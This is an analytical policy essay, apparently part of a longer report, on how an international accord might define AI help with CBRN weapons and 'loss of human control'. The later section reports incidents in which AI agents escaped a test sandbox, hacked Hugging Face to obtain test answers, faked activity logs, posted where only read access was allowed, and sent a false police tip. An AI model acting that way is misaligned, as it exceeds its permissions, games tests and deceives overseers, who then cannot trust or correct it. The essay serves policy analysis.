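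Sofi argues for a new duty on all AI companies to disclose their CBRN evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. The main evidence is that Anthropic dropped a voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before its models crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment, which appeared in earlier versions of its safety policy, with public goals that it describes as non-binding, arguing that unilateral commitments do not work if competitors carry on. Sofi also finds that companies voluntarily publish evaluations of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but rarely explain whether the same models could assist a chemical attack or help someone get around export controls.

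The Finnish and Norwegian leaders have also called for control of frontier models. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution they propose to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

One difficulty with mandatory disclosure is finding someone to receive the results. The OPCW's experts advised it to hire data scientists and software engineers, which suggests that it could not yet judge a frontier model's evaluations by itself. Its mandate covers only chemicals, and the biological convention has no comparable organisation. Whoever received the results would also need good security, because a detailed account of which dangerous questions a model answers well would be useful to an attacker.

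On balance, the argument for new duties is stronger, but they do not require a new prohibition. Helping a terrorist obtain nerve agent is already illegal nearly everywhere, and a new ban on doing it with AI would change little if it still depended on what the helper knew. An accord could leave the existing bans in place and require each government to make developers test their models for weapons assistance before release, fix the problems they find and report the results to a national authority. Resolution 1540 similarly required states to pass certain laws but left the details to them. The duty to test would apply whether or not the developer knew about the person seeking help, but it would have to specify how much help is too much.

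## When an AI system's help amounts to enabling a weapon

Help from an AI system is usually called enablement when it makes obtaining or using a WMD possible or materially easier. Without the word "materially", the definition would cover almost any tool that helps a little, including ones nobody wants to ban, such as a translation program used by an attacker who cannot read English.

Researchers measure this help as uplift, the difference between what someone can do with and without the AI system. Only one of those situations happens in a real attack, so a court might establish that a poisoner consulted a chatbot, but not what the poisoner would have managed without it. Testers therefore compare groups of volunteers who have the model with groups who don't, or ask experts to judge what the model adds. The result depends on whom they test, what they compare the model with, which stage of the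 work they examine and how large an effect they count as uplift.

### Who is asking, and what else they could use

The same AI model could save a trained scientist weeks of work and mislead a novice. A beginner may not understand a correct answer about virology, and a virologist may already know it, but a chemist moving into biology could gain a great deal from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the model on 1 September, describes exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to plan attacks with it. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while users who didn't tended to carry them forward.

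A state weapons programme already has laboratories and specialists, so a model may speed up its work without giving it anything it lacked. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes, according to the change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The definitions in its September 2026 system card refer instead to individuals, groups and teams.

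The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of actor. Suppose a volunteer has to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Almost any chatbot would help enormously compared with having no internet connection. It would help much less compared with having a search engine, and a volunteer who already had last year's best model might gain very little from this year's. All three comparisons are legitimate, so governments that use different baselines could reach different verdicts on the same model.

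The stage of the attack that a model helps with also matters. An attacker has to choose a weapon, get the materials, make the weapon and deliver it, and help with one of these stages is worth little to someone who is bound to fail at another. Testing one stage at a time is much easier than testing the whole sequence, but small gains can multiply. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent stages, it would multiply the overall chance by about 5.4, yet a rule against doubling the chance at any single stage would allow it.

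### Illustration: from 0.1% to 0.5%

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 0.1% to 0.5%. This change sounds alarming when described as a fivefold increase, but not when described as a rise of 0.4 percentage points. If 1,000 novices tried, the expected number of successes would rise from one to five.

Suppose the same model raises a trained scientist's chance from 20% to 24%.

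| | Novices | Trained scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without the model | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance with the model | 0.5% | 24% |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.2 |
| Difference | 0.4 points | 4 points |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 4 | 40 |
| If the accord forbids doubling the chance | Forbidden | Allowed |
| If the accord forbids adding a full point | Allowed | Forbidden |

The ratio test and the difference test disagree about both groups. The danger to potential victims depends on the number of extra successes, which also depends on how many people try. If 1,000 novices and 20 scientists tried, the model would add four successes among the novices and 0.8 among the scientists, so the novices would be the bigger worry despite the smaller difference. Nobody knows how many people would try, and a helpful model might lead more people to try, an effect that neither test measures. If the better odds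 attracted another 2,000 novices, the expected number of successes among novices would be 15 rather than five.

Ratios also mislead when the starting chance of success is very low or very high. A model that improved someone's chance from one in a billion to one in a million would have a ratio of 1,000, but 1,000 attempts would produce only 0.001 expected successes. A state laboratory that already had a 60% chance could never double it, so a ban on help that doubles the chance of success would never apply to help for that laboratory. A ratio test suits novices, provided the drafters add a minimum chance below which the ratio is ignored. A difference test makes more sense for experts and states.

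### How three companies draw the line

The leading AI companies have had to write definitions of this kind for their own safety policies. Their thresholds are weaker than a red line because they trigger safeguards rather than a ban. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

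Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind sets out its threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework, and the wording below comes from the September 2025 version.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Kind of weapon | How much help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significant help to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | None in the definition |
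| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Does the job of a scarce specialist | The same team, which would have to recruit a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known chemical or biological threats | Meaningful help that enables them to create the threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Highly dangerous novel threats; also known regulated biological ones if no human is involved | Enables the expert to develop the threat, or completes the whole process without people | None in the definition |
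| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | Adds expected harm on a severe scale | None in the definition |

Only OpenAI dates its baseline, which is the tools available in 2021. These include search engines and scientific databases but not modern chatbots, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 has no baseline, but the scale its outside experts use to score uplift does. A score of 0 means the model provides nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Higher scores compare the model's help with a person's. A 1 is like a junior specialist summarising the literature, a 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is like getting rare insights from a world-leading expert.

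Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to the count of extra successes in the illustration, because it refers to expected harm. It is also the only one of the three companies' definitions here that covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Applying it requires an estimate of how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do. None of the definitions contains a number. The company policies rely on "significant", "meaningful" and "severe", just as the declarations from Beijing and Seoul rely on "substantially" and "meaningfully assist".

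Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, saying the new version would track the danger better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording is narrower, because it is based only on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways a model might help someone develop a new weapon.

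The objection affects which models would violate an accord. In June, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model did not reach CB-2, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." If an accord banned significant uplift to well-resourced groups, Anthropic would have come close to admitting a violation. The same model stayed below the threshold when the test was whether it could replace a specialist.

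### Where Anthropic placed its autumn models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has passed CB-1, so it assumes that its strongest models have and protects them accordingly. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model, was also below CB-2.

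The evidence for these verdicts comes mainly from exercises with people. In tests of Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The wide disagreement among the chemistry experts is a bad sign for a treaty that depends on such scores.

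Another exercise tested whether the model could replace specialists. Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It still placed the model below CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

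Mythos 5.2 did better. Its testers worked on different problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's results, in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. CB-2 is defined by replacing specialists, so the low feasibility scores counted for more than the time saved. If it were defined by time saved, the increase from 8.4 days to 15 in about two months might have mattered a great deal.

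Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have put it above, and doubted that the method would detect a sudden leap in ability before release. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the earlier model, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion rested on shortcomings people noticed while working with that model. Such expert judgement may be good enough for a company deciding which filters to switch on, but it would cause trouble in an accord, because one government could hardly accuse another of crossing a threshold that nobody can identify in advance.

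Bacteriophages also show why a definition should refer to weapons rather than to the design of new organisms in general. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete bacteriophage genomes. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which is promising for medicine as antibiotics lose their effect. These viruses do not infect people, and the developers of the AI models had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

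A ban on AI that can design a working virus would have covered this research, but a ban on helping someone obtain a biological weapon would not. Under the second ban, regulators would face the harder question of how much the same methods would help someone who supplied the missing data. The team was highly skilled, so its success is little evidence of what a novice could do.

### A trial with 153 novices

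The best evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, recruited around Boston in the summer of 2025. They had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other half, including the AI summaries on search engines.

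The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. They got objectives and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

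| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks (the main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main outcome, the group with AI did slightly worse. The ratio of its success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The gap on growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

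Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to show much more, mainly because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success across the central tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against an enormous effect from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

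The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot settle the question for models released a year or more later. Participants often failed at assembling DNA because the models gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors and that people are getting better at using AI, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything in secret.

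The more recent exercises with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 do not fill this gap. They tested written plans, mostly by people with scientific training, and had no comparison group working without AI. Laboratory results can differ widely from plans. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, while human experts averaged 0.22. Yet participants in the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, even though their models had been chosen partly for their results on that same test. A treaty threshold based on a test score would be easy to check, but it could be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

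Trials are also poor at detecting the rare successes that matter most. Suppose a model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, as in the illustration. A trial the size of this one would have about a 63% chance of producing no successes in either group. By a standard approximation, detecting that effect four times out of five would take about 2,900 people in each group. Governments are unlikely to put almost 6,000 novices in laboratories for two months every time a company releases a model, so regulators will have to rely on easier tasks and expert judgement as substitutes.

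### The baseline problem

If an accord compares each new model with what people could already use, every release makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose the accord forbids any model that doubles a novice's chance of success compared with the previous model, and each new model raises that chance by 50%. After five releases, the novice's chance is 7.6 times what it was at the start, although no model has broken the rule.

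Open-weight models make this worse. Once a capable model is freely available, a rival developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that its own product adds nothing to what an attacker already has. California's definition of catastrophic risk limits this defence because it does not treat information as publicly available if the only other source is another AI model.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids the problem, since later releases cannot change what was available in 2021. If the first model in the example above were compared with 2021 tools, the second would already be over the limit, because its chance would be 2.25 times the original. But a fixed date has a drawback that grows with time. By 2035 a small model running on an old phone might give more help than the tools of 2021 did, and a ban would cover it even though removing it would make nobody safer.

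Testers would also struggle to recreate the conditions of 2021. Hong and colleagues had to block AI on both devices and the network, and four people in the internet group still reported occasionally using it to study. Few young volunteers today have learned to research a subject without AI, so a control group that has to do so may perform worse than a similar group would have in 2021, which would exaggerate the model's uplift.

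A fixed baseline is still the better choice for the ban itself. A moving baseline could allow any amount of danger as long as it increased in small steps. A fixed one might be too strict for some old models, but a government can tolerate that and can amend the rule. Comparisons with current tools remain useful for deciding which breaches to pursue first.

### What a precise definition gives away

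Suppose the accord listed 20 laboratory problems that no publicly available model may solve. Developers and inspectors would know exactly what to test for. But an attacker could also use the list to learn which steps leading experts consider hardest and which are worth learning. A careless developer could also train its model to fail those 20 problems while leaving the model's other capabilities in the subject unchanged.

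The parties to the chemical weapons treaty accepted a similar risk when they listed the Novichok agents, publishing the chemical families in exchange for better monitoring. The trade-off looks worse for AI, because the sensitive information would be about methods and obstacles, and a model might help an attacker use it.

Companies currently publish part of what they know. Anthropic's system cards include the wording of the thresholds, the scoring scale, the general nature of each test and the scores, but not the dangerous questions or the answers. Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions and a section on their scope. This seems a reasonable compromise for a company, but it limits what outsiders can check. When Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not stated what result would trigger CB-2, readers of the public documents could not tell whether the company was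 keeping the figure secret or did not have one.

An accord could separate the two kinds of information. The public text would state whom the rule protects against, the baseline and the size of effect, none of which helps anyone build a weapon. A confidential annex would contain the tasks, and testers would publish only whether a model had passed. But if every party could read the annex, governments suspected of running weapons programmes would see it. If only a few could, the rest would have to accept verdicts from the countries that build the models. Many governments already resent being excluded by a similar division in the nuclear field.

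### A draft clause, tested on four cases

A clause that took account of these problems might read:

> Each party shall prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction, including its own agencies, from giving unvetted users access to an AI system that enables a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. A system enables such a weapon if, once those users have removed every safeguard they can, it at least doubles their chance of completing any essential stage in obtaining or using one, compared with the tools publicly available at the end of 2021.

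The clause applies to suppliers regardless of what they knew about the person asking, so the clause avoids the gap in existing laws that punish only knowing assistance. "Unvetted users" are people whose identity and purpose nobody has checked. Testers would use novices and ordinary science graduates to represent them. An annex would have to set a minimum chance of success, or the clause would forbid help that raised the chance from one in a billion to two in a billion. The annex would also need a rule for small gains that multiply across several stages.

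A university scientist might want a model's help to design a vaccine against a dangerous virus. If the model is good enough at virology, the clause prevents the company from offering that help to the general public, but the company can still help the scientist after vetting them. Anthropic already does roughly this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model, while organisations that pass a check can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

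Such filters often stop legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on an earlier public model by about 85% because so many had been false alarms, though it continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The vaccine designer would still have had to apply for access. That is easy for a large American university but may not be for a small laboratory in Kenya that no American company has heard of. Kenya's government could fairly object that a rule meant to prevent weapons was restricting who could do biology. Drafters would have to give such laboratories a way to be vetted that did not depend on a foreign company's goodwill.

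A student asks a model how a well-known toxin affects the body, and the model gives the explanation found in any pharmacology textbook. The clause allows this answer because those textbooks were available in 2021, so the answer does not double anyone's chance of making a weapon. But the clause does not exempt all public information. A model could double a novice's chance using only published facts, by gathering hundreds of them from scattered sources, putting them in order and correcting the novice's mistakes. A blanket exemption would therefore allow one of the main ways a model can help someone make a weapon.

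**A state biodefence laboratory.** Government scientists use a model to study how a pathogen might evade existing treatments, so that they can prepare better ones. The government has vetted them, so their access does not breach the clause. But it could vet the staff of a secret weapons programme in the same way. Removing the word "unvetted" would not help much, because the clause would still miss scientists who are already too likely to succeed for their chance to double. It would also shut out the vaccine designer. A clause about supplying AI to the public is the wrong tool here. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons work, and no wording can show whether the laboratory is complying.

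**A model with its safeguards removed.** If a company offers a powerful model on its own servers, with filters that block dangerous requests and that users cannot switch off, testers should leave the filters on and try to get around them, as a determined user would. If the company published the same model's weights, testers would have to remove the filters and refusals first, because users could. Under this approach, the open-weight biology model from the earlier sections would be in breach on the day of its release in March if its knowledge alone was enough to double a novice's chance.

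This would effectively limit how capable an open-weight model could be in biology and chemistry, and the limit might be low if testers took the 2021 baseline literally. Governments that value open models, including several that signed the Paris Call, would resist it. The clause also covers only the removal of safeguards. If an outsider taught the published model new skills with data the company had never used, the drafters would have to decide whether the company was still responsible for the result. A thief who copied the weights of the model on the company's servers would have the unprotected version even though the company had given no one access, so the accord would need a separate duty to keep such weights secure.

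## What "loss of human control" means

If a thief copies the weights of a company's AI model, the thief controls that copy and the company does not. Whether this is a loss of human control depends on whose control matters. Anyone defining the phrase has to settle who is supposed to have control, what they are supposed to control, and how much control is enough.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of the subject often leave control undefined. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control is always relative to a person or group. If a bank's AI system moves money exactly as the managers want, the managers are in control, but the customers may not be. Control also exists at different levels. A city whose traffic software fails has lost control of its traffic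 lights but not of its budget or its police.

In policy documents, "loss of human control" mostly means losing control over an AI system. Chin and colleagues use it to mean losing control over the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People can lose one kind of control while keeping the other. Suppose a faulty AI system stopped food deliveries and engineers switched it off within the hour. The engineers would have controlled the system throughout, but the people who went hungry would have lost some control over their lives, even though no AI gained it.

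### Four things with the same name

In its mildest sense, "loss of control" means an incident in which a system exceeds its instructions and people then stop it. For example, an AI agent with permission only to read a website starts posting on it, and its operator switches it off the next morning.

The phrase can also refer to a runaway system, one that nobody can stop. It might run on computers its developer cannot find, or defeat every attempt to shut it down.

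Humans can gradually hand over control to AI without the AI misbehaving. Suppose a country lets AI run its electricity grid, and the software does the job so well that the grid company stops training human controllers. After 15 years, the company can still switch the software off, but the power would go out and nobody would know how to restore it.

In a power grab, one person or group uses AI to escape everyone else's control. A president with self-operating drones and surveillance systems no longer depends on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. The AI obeys the president perfectly, but voters, judges and legislators have lost control of the president.

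A single rule could hardly cover all four cases. Operators can correct a bounded incident afterwards, but governments have to prevent a runaway system. A gradual handover results from many purchases that each looked sensible. Making AI more obedient would help against runaway systems, but it would also help the president.

### What each definition covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large group of experts, describes general-purpose AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control," where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible." The word "anyone's" excludes the cases of the thief and the president, because somebody still controls the AI in both. The electricity grid arguably fits the wording, because regaining control of it would be extremely costly. But a footnote limits the discussion to active loss of control and sets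 aside passive loss through over-reliance on AI.

The report's 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left open whether a very difficult and expensive recovery counted. The 2026 wording makes clear that it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, keeps the older phrase but explicitly includes people passively ceding control. One weakness of "no clear path" is that engineers may find a path days after seeing none, so whether control counts as lost could change during an incident.

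The EU's definition has a much lower threshold. The safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and because the definition says "reliably", an occasional failure might be too. Stix and colleagues argue that an AI system that cheats on a test could already meet this definition. They also mention a coding system that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The code lists concentration of power elsewhere, as an example of a risk that companies should consider, so it treats a power grab as a separate problem.

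California's SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Under the text in AGORA, developers must report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law's definition of catastrophic risk refers instead to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If a user tricks a model into ignoring the developer's rules, the model has, on a literal reading, evaded the developer's control, even though a person is still directing it.

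Stix and colleagues tried to replace a single definition with degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from an American threshold for national-level events.
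- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

This scale lets officials say an incident was real without calling it a catastrophe. However, it is meant to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, and Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. A harmless model that nobody could delete has no obvious place on the scale, because it would be impossible to stop but cost almost nothing. The least costly of the 12 scenarios came to $30 billion, and none was a mere deviation, the only kind of event that AI companies have reported.

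The table shows how these definitions apply to the four meanings. Some entries are open to interpretation, because none of the drafters had this four-way division in mind.

| Definition | Bounded incident | Runaway system | Gradual handover | Power grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Yes | No, a footnote sets it aside | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably | Yes | Doubtful while the off switch works | No, listed separately |
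| SB 53's reporting rule | Only if someone is hurt | Only if someone is hurt | Probably not | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, usually as a deviation | Yes, if the harm is extreme | No, left out as too uncertain | No |
| Singapore Consensus | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, if it defeats someone's goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Chin and colleagues' definition covers all four, but it also covers a great deal else. They acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has long been possible and does not require very advanced AI. This breadth makes the definition useful for working out how people lose control, but a government could not promise that nobody will ever fail to achieve a goal because of AI.

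American legislators have also defined loss of control broadly. A Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote counts a system operating beyond its intended scope as a loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives proposed in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". According to Ted Lieu's office, that term means a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. This would include an attack by a criminal in full command of the model, since the developer did not intend the attack.

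Depending on the definition, loss of control can also be correctly described as a daily event or as something that may never happen. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail is technically a case of it. In that sense, it happens every day. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found the scenarios it examined only weakly plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It also noted that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

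### Did anyone lose control in 2026?

The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face had been taking a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had confined them to an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

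LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI employees found the agents' traces in the company's logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI. OpenAI has said that its security team also noticed unusual activity during the incident, according to The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in 'Unprecedented' Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing*. Both accounts can be true if the team noticed the activity without realising where it led.

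Chin and colleagues argue that control requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. By this account, the failure was in sensing. The agents ran inside OpenAI's systems, so the company could presumably have shut them down at any point, but it had no reason to because it did not know that they were attacking another company. Hugging Face's defences stopped the attack.

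The incident was not a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, it was a deviation, since nobody has reported damage close to $1.4 billion. Under the EU code's wording, it probably was a loss of control, because OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably. The OECD incident database entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) refers to "a failure in control and containment", though the database does not represent the OECD's official views.

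The AI Kill Switch Act would also have applied, but OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until at least five days after the attack ended, so an order to shut them down would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

California never had to decide whether OpenAI had lost control, because nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena found that the only category in the law that could apply was the one for models that deceive their developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the first requirement was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone, and the increased risk looked hardest to show.

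On 10 August an official from California's emergency services office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents. It found that around 1,200 of them had discovered a shared message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are further evidence of deception, but they do not show how much the risk of a catastrophe had grown. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law.

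European officials have been more willing to use the phrase. News emerged in September that thousands of OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages in May on a German website that they were only allowed to read. A European Commission spokesperson said, "It is not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost," according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. The agents had bypassed restrictions and deceived the site's security systems, but they were far from unstoppable.

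The legal consequences are less clear than the language. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice, but some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that in early December the Commission was considering formal investigations of both companies but had so far sent only requests for information.

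Anthropic's incidents were smaller. The company disclosed three break-ins in July. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which it published in October, described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some of US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

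In one case, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police site marked the tip as spam, and about two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it. Anthropic took far longer to notice the tip than OpenAI took to notice the attack on Hugging Face, but the tip did far less damage, so the time a company takes to notice an incident is a poor measure of how serious the incident is.

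The definitions apply to the October actions much as they do to the attack on Hugging Face. The actions fall well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Stix and colleagues would class them as minor deviations, and California's loss of control category would not apply without an injury. The EU wording arguably covers them, because people cannot reliably direct a model that works around restrictions.

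If an accord had banned loss of control in the EU's sense, several leading developers would have broken it within a few months. The EU's technology commissioner has cited similar incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that test models. A ban that most of the industry broke so quickly would either stop AI development or lose all authority. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, would not have covered any of these incidents, including an attack on another company that happened without the developer's knowledge.

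The better solution is to use different terms for different duties. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can define reportable incidents broadly where reporting takes little effort, and keep narrow categories for heavier obligations. An accord could likewise require developers to report bounded incidents, which the Paris Call already describes as "AI control incidents", and reserve "loss of control" for a runaway system. Gradual handover and power grabs would need their own provisions, or the parties should say openly that they have left them out.

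### "Human control" as diplomatic language

Diplomats mostly use "human control" to discuss how much of a military decision commanders deliberately hand to software, which is a different problem from losing control of an AI system. For example, an AI system that recommends a nuclear strike may be working as its designers intended.

The best-known text comes from a meeting between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It was the first time the two countries had together taken such a step on AI and nuclear weapons.

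The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, but AI can affect that decision much earlier. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's mission, helping it analyse vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warned that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a reported attack, and an AI system has assessed the radar data and ranked the options. If the president approves the top option, a human has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, even though the president may have had no practical way to reach a different one.

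The United Nations has addressed nuclear command more directly. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution encourages states to study the dangers together and calls on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to ensure that humans have ultimate control over the use of the weapons.

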